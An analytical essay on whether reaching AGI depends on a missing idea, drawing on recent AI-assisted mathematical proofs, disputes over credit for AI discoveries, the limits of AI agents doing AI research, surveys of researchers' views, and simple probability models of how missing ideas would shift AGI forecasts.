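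*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This suggests that the proof combines a huge number of known results, but it could still contain a new concept. Nobody has read the whole proof. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge has said that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out may make no sense.

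Mathematicians have judged the proof of the Riemann hypothesis very differently. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that it may be mathematics' "Move 37", the move in a 2016 Go match that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Kanjilal (2026) reports in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof and compared the approach to strip-mining. Both judgements could be right, since a proof can contain a brilliant idea that nobody has yet extracted.

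OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is easier to classify. Solving the theory's Millennium problem requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is sound. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, though they also said they didn't fully understand the written proof.

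That proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said Balaban's programme was very complex but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If Witten is right about Balaban's programme, the model completed a long proof whose main ideas already existed.

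The May result on Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is better evidence of originality. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that one mathematician credited AI with "ingenious ideas" of its own, and that another, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

These cases are fairly strong evidence that AI systems can connect known ideas in ways that experts had missed. But in every case somebody had already stated the problem, so they are weak evidence that AI can invent concepts that change which problems people work on. Still, AI research may need only new connections between known ideas. For example, the transformer's inventors built a network almost entirely out of attention, a mechanism that researchers had already added to older networks.

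### Who had the idea

Even when a discovery is real, it can be hard to tell how much the AI system contributed. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group supplied the central observation, Claude may still have done useful work, but the case would show little about its ability to find new ideas.

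The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had released related AI-assisted results hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had used drafts they kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denied this and said an internal investigation had confirmed that his prompts could not have influenced the system. But it also says it started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even a rumour helps, because a company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem it believes can be solved.

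People also choose which problems AI systems work on. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. OpenAI's October results needed far less human guidance, but its staff still picked the problems. A fair test of invention would let the AI system choose its own problems and would record everything people told it.

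### Research on AI itself

A new learning method is harder to check than a theorem. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a rejected attempt wastes little time or compute. Testing a learning method requires training a network, and results from a small network may be misleading, as they would have been for the transformer.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this difference won't matter much. According to Mowshowitz, he argued after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He is probably right about tasks such as making training code run faster, where a program can measure the gain in minutes. But a search has far fewer chances to learn from failure when a learning principle can be tested only through six months on a job or a training run costing $1 billion.

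AI is doing a growing share of this work, according to the companies' own measurements. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. People still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation. It also doesn't measure how good the ideas are. Anthropic later reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

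OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that a person had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So OpenAI is mainly claiming that the system can run experiments and solve problems people give it.

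Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Both models are also weaker than the one that solved Navier–Stokes. Still, the agents fell short in research judgement rather than programming, as the argument about missing ideas would predict.

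There is also some evidence that cheap AI labour runs into other limits. The writer Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because some tokens probably went into designing better experiments or into work that the count leaves out. But each experiment also needs chips, and adding agents doesn't free up chips that another team is using.

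### When the help would compound

AI's help with research would compound if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Suppose a discovery makes AI software twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. They look for the next doubling, which is harder to find because the easier improvements have gone. If k is how much faster research goes with twice as many researchers, and d is how much more work the next doubling takes, then:

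time to the next doubling = (d / k) × time to the last one

Progress accelerates only if k is larger than d. For illustration, let d be 2 and let the first doubling take 12 months. With k at 2.6, the next two take about 9 and 7 months. With k at 1.5, they take 16 and 21. (This leaves out any improvement in the quality of each AI researcher, which could matter more than their number.)

The 2.6 figure comes from a September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Naam, they assume that doubling research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, as long as the problems don't get harder. In an earlier model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so k equals 2.

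Naam thinks both assumptions are far too optimistic for AI agents working in parallel. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents finish many jobs sooner, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and sometimes disappears. He tentatively estimates that the feedback from better software to faster research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet strong enough. Naam admits that there is little data on large teams of agents, and a better way to divide the work could change his estimate.

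In the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 90 years, which might seem to be evidence against his view. He points out that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. Running the same model with 100 agents, then 1,000, would show whether the solution required 10,000. Epoch's tests of Astra fit his view better, because more attempts on the hardest problems didn't help.

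The Riemann proof is a small example of AI results building on one another. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI's bulk release, which helped a mathematician and another company's model finish the much bigger proof on 16 November. New results in mathematics are free to copy and can be checked without building anything, so AI research may not move as quickly.

Genewein and colleagues note that accelerating growth of this kind would in theory become infinite within a finite time, but in real systems something normally slows it first. They also think a weaker form of self-improvement is probably already under way, in which models help produce better training data for their successors.

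If AGI depends on one missing idea, however, AI systems only have to find it once, which doesn't require an accelerating loop. Naam's evidence is therefore a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against AI finding an idea as important as the transformer, although he also doubts that parallel agents help much with conceptual breakthroughs.

### Searching among known ideas

The most serious objection is that AI systems with weak generalization will search known ideas very thoroughly and miss the new one that is needed. Training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, which does little to encourage questioning how people have framed a problem. In the Tsinghua experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models better at producing solutions they could already find. If today's learning methods share a hidden mistake, thousands of agents trained by them may all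 overlook it, and running a million would add very little variety.

People are also trained on existing ideas, and most researchers never invent a new principle. The objection therefore depends on AI systems being worse at inventing principles than the best human researchers. That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence in early 2026, but it is less secure now that a model has helped to connect parts of number theory that specialists had not connected.

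A suitable test would give an AI system only a broad aim, such as learning more from less data, and the research literature up to a fixed date. The objection would fail if the system proposed a learning method that specialists could not find in earlier work, and another laboratory showed that the method's advantage held as networks grew. The researchers would have to publish every prompt and failed proposal so that others could tell whether a person had supplied the idea or picked one lucky success out of thousands of failures.

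A historical version of the test would be cheaper. A company could train a model only on text written before 2017, checking that no later text had slipped in, then ask it for a better language model than the LSTM and see whether it arrives at something like the transformer. Success would be strong evidence that AI systems can find missing ideas themselves, though failure would prove little because the model would have much less text to learn from. An AI system's proof of the Yang–Mills mass gap would also be strong evidence, if Witten is right that nobody has laid the groundwork for one.

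## What researchers say, and how a missing idea changes a forecast

Most AI researchers who have answered survey questions on the subject doubt that scaling today's methods will lead to AGI. A forecaster can't infer from their doubt when AGI will arrive, because someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect researchers to find it next year.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling existing systems would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A panel of 24 researchers surveyed the society's wider community as well as working on a report about the future of the field from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The survey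 received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025).

They judged whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and they could have read that phrase in several ways. In early 2025, "current approaches" might have meant pre-training alone or also reasoning models like o1. "Scaling up" seems to leave out better algorithms. Altman, who expects many medium-sized breakthroughs but no big one, could reasonably have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks the current approach needs only a better memory. The 76% therefore includes both people who expect a few new components and people who expect a new principle of learning.

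Press reports made the result sound more precise than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applies the 76% to all 475 respondents and to large language models. But the question covered all current approaches, and respondents could skip any topic. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between these, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

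About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, an older approach to AI. Anyone who believes this will naturally doubt that scaling neural networks is enough. The survey is good evidence of what this community thought in early 2025, but a survey of engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic might well have produced a different majority.

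### An older question about methods

For a survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

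Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Today's systems rely mainly on these last three, but no option described using them together on a huge scale. Methods that were "currently completely unknown" got 32.5%.

That last figure is the survey's closest measure of belief in a missing idea, but it doesn't mean that a third of the experts thought one was necessary. A respondent could tick that option alongside neural networks just because she expected someone to invent something useful. The transformer, which appeared four years later, would have counted as an unknown method in 2013.

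The answers also suggest that some people didn't take the question very literally. Nearly 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4.1% said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and they call the options an eclectic mix.

The overall median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. They don't report a separate median for those who chose unknown methods, but those respondents evidently didn't expect a much longer wait than everyone else.

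### Hassabis and Karpathy

Two prominent researchers think that AGI needs more than scaling but would still build on current methods. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it may take one or two more breakthroughs, combined with continued scaling. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, yet in 2025 he still gave it about even odds by 2030.

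Continual learning is on his list of missing abilities. If he counts it as one of the breakthroughs still needed, he disagrees about the label with Genewein and colleagues at his own company, who call it an evolution of the current approach.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern because they lacked continual learning, handled images and other kinds of data too poorly, and weren't good enough at using a computer. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and his ten-year estimate was an intuition from long experience in the field. He uses OpenAI's old definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he objects to the common practice of excluding physical work.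 He later said his forecast was optimistic and seemed pessimistic only compared with the industry's.

Parts of Karpathy's list have probably aged, since models have become better at working with images and operating software. Continual learning has aged least.

| Researcher | Affiliation | What may be missing | Does scaling still help? | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Perhaps nothing | Yes | 90% within ten years, about even odds within one to three (February 2026) |
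| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | One or two breakthroughs | Yes | About even odds by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs (in 2025) | Continual learning, better use of images and computers | Yes, along with better data and algorithms | About ten years (October 2025) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | A way of learning that generalizes as well as people do | Yes, but it won't be enough | 5 to 20 years (November 2025) |
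| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | A world model learned by observation | For products, but not as a route to human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer (2024) |
| Richard Sutton | Oak Lab | Goals and continual learning from experience | Yes, if the system learns from experience | None in his 2025 interview |
| Gary Marcus | New York University (emeritus) | Explicit symbols and rules | Only up to a point | None, but he has bet on five tasks for 2029 |

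Sutskever's date is for a system that learns like a person, while Amodei's is for a "country of geniuses in a data center". Even so, the researchers who think the most is missing don't always give the latest dates. LeCun wants to replace the foundation of today's systems and Karpathy wants to repair it, yet both have mentioned a timeline of a decade. LeCun's 2024 statement, which Sarma and colleagues quote, allows for a much longer wait.

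### What two institutions make of the disagreement

Sarma and colleagues at RAND say that whether current methods are enough to reach AGI is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and they call it the "capability crux." They divide it into two questions, whether models will keep improving at the largest scales and whether those improvements will ever add up to general intelligence. Sutskever answers yes to the first and no to the second.

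Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't settle much. The useful evidence would be whether the models become reliable at unfamiliar problems, working out causes, and long, multi-step tasks. If they remained unreliable after a massive increase in compute, the case for a missing idea would be stronger. But Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design a test that cleanly separates real generalization from sophisticated use of familiar patterns.

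RAND doesn't choose between the two sides. Its text deserves a little extra caution, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, and all three companies have bet heavily on scaling. Still, it presents both positions fairly.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind sound more certain. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the whole current recipe, not just pre-training, is insufficient for human-level AGI, though they don't cite a survey for this. The additions they have in mind include much longer or unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and better decisions in interactive environments. Large research communities are already working on all of these.

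The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. RAND's believers in scaling also expect incremental improvements, which could include much of DeepMind's list. Few people on either side think a company could reach AGI by adding chips without improving today's methods. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining work is the kind that laboratories do every year.

Genewein and colleagues can only suggest what a true paradigm shift might look like. A network might use spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, or run on analog hardware. Companies might use reinforcement learning from the start of training instead of adding it later, or build an explicit world model into the system. A new design might also avoid mathematical limits on what current networks can compute. They consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict, but expect them mainly when attempts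 to extend the current approach stop working. That matters for forecasts because it suggests researchers would search harder for a new principle if progress slowed.

### Interests, selection and old answers

People who say that scaling is enough often work for companies that are raising money to scale. Sarma and colleagues note that the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year, which suggests that they take their own forecasts seriously. But the companies that spend the most also tend to predict the earliest dates, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of those dates. A company might also spend heavily without believing that AGI is close, because it doesn't want to risk a competitor getting there first.

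The sceptics have interests too. Like Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton have co-founded companies whose appeal to investors depends on current methods being incomplete. University researchers can't afford to train the largest models, so they would have a bigger role if ideas mattered more than chips. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that Francesca Rossi, who chaired the AAAI panel, is among those questioning whether bigger models are enough. She is an IBM Fellow, and IBM is not among the leading developers of very large models. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, and people often join a company because they already believe in its approach.

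The surveys have a related problem, because people choose whether to answer. Only 170 of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom contacted answered. About two-thirds of those 170 had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. One conference attracted believers in building general AI directly, and the other attracted many critics of large claims. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 answered.

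Survey answers also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, the most recent large survey of AI researchers available to Sarma and colleagues was conducted in 2023. Its median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. Asking the question differently could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The AAAI responses are newer, but they predate the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the recent mathematical proofs. Some respondents may have changed their minds since, and others may think those results have little to do with their doubts.

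In March 2025 Anthropic optimistically predicted that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. People will soon be able to check that forecast if they can agree on what counts as powerful.

### An illustration of the wait

Suppose that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, and that ideas of the right kind arrive at random, on average one every four years. This figure is invented for illustration. The chance of finding one particular idea within t years is then:

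1 − e^(−t/4)

Setting this to one-half gives a median wait of 2.8 years. The median is shorter than the four-year average because a few very long waits raise the average.

If AGI needs two ideas, it matters whether researchers can look for both at once. Perhaps nobody can work out how a model should store new skills until somebody has found out how to learn them from a few examples. The search for the second idea then starts only when the first is complete, and the chance of having both within t years is:

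1 − e^(−t/4) × (1 + t/4)

If separate teams can look for the two ideas in parallel, each at the same rate, the chance is:

(1 − e^(−t/4))²

| What AGI needs | Median wait | Median wait at twice the rate | Chance within five years, at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 71% |
| Two ideas, sought in parallel | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 51% |
| Two ideas, one after the other | 6.7 years | 3.4 years | 36% |

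A forecaster who is unsure whether anything is missing can combine these. Say she gives a 40% chance that no new idea is needed and that AGI will arrive within three years. She gives the other 60% to two ideas found one after the other. Her chance of AGI within five years is:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.36 ≈ 0.61

At the same rate, a colleague who is certain that exactly one idea is missing would put the chance of AGI within five years at 71%. He expects AGI sooner than she does, even though she thinks today's methods may well be enough. So someone can believe an idea is missing and still expect AGI early. The forecast also depends on how many ideas are missing, the order in which they have to come and how fast the search goes.

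The same arithmetic makes Hassabis's position look less odd. If AGI is equally likely to need one more idea or two in succession, the chance of reaching it within five years is about 53%, close to the even odds he gave in 2025 for 2030. He may have reached his figure in a different way.

The illustration leaves out the time it takes to turn an idea into a finished system. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, but GPT-3 didn't appear until 2020. If the two missing ideas need another two years of engineering and training, the forecaster's 61% falls to about 50%.

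### Why the rate is hard to estimate

We can estimate the rate of breakthroughs by counting past ones, but the result depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. Counting only the transformer and the first reasoning models gives two in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, or one every seven years. Adding large-scale pre-training and training from human feedback gives four, or one every three and a half years.

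Agreeing on the list wouldn't help much, because it would still be short. If everyone accepted exactly three breakthroughs in those 14 years, and breakthroughs arrived at random, a 90% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one every two years to one every 17. In the example above, moving from the fast end to the slow end lowers the chance of AGI within five years from about 83% to 42%.

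The past may also be a poor guide to the idea AGI needs. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, which would make the next one take longer to find. But far more people now work on AI, they have much more compute for testing ideas, and AI systems do some of the work. If DeepMind's researchers are right about when paradigm shifts happen, these shifts would also become more frequent if current methods stalled.

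A forecaster should also revise her estimate when a missing idea isn't found. She might think it equally likely that the idea will take two years on average or 20. If five years pass without it, the chance that the 20-year average is right rises from 50% to about 90%. A long unsuccessful search is evidence that the problem is hard, so she should expect a later date than she first did. The simple formula assumes a fixed rate, so it would give the same expected further wait as on the first day.

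### Two published forecasts

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* includes two algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027, although Sarma and colleagues treat it as the most detailed public statement of the scaling view, in which better algorithms matter much less than more compute. One breakthrough gives models a richer internal memory than written reasoning, and the other lets them learn more efficiently from difficult tasks they have solved. The scenario's main milestones are an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers and, later, one that outperforms the best AI researchers. Both are narrower than the working definition of AGI.

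At one idea every four years, the chance of finding two in succession within two years of the scenario's publication is about 9%. Even odds would require one roughly every 14 months. In the scenario, AI systems triple the pace of algorithmic progress by early 2027, which makes that rate more plausible. So the early date depends more on the assumption that AI can find missing ideas very quickly than on the assumption that none are missing. Naam's doubts about large teams of agents are a serious objection to that first assumption.

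In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra used "biological anchors", drawn from the human brain and evolution, to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware and steadily improving algorithms. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, models of this kind assume that computation equivalent to the brain's would lead to AGI, which nobody has demonstrated.

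A missing idea would delay AGI in a forecast like Cotra's only if the search took longer than the growth in compute, because researchers can look for ideas while companies are still building up compute. Under the illustrative rate, the chance of finding two successive ideas in the 18 years between 2022 and 2040 is about 94%, so in most cases researchers would have the ideas before there was enough compute. The sooner a forecaster expects enough compute, the more the forecast date depends on how quickly researchers find the idea.
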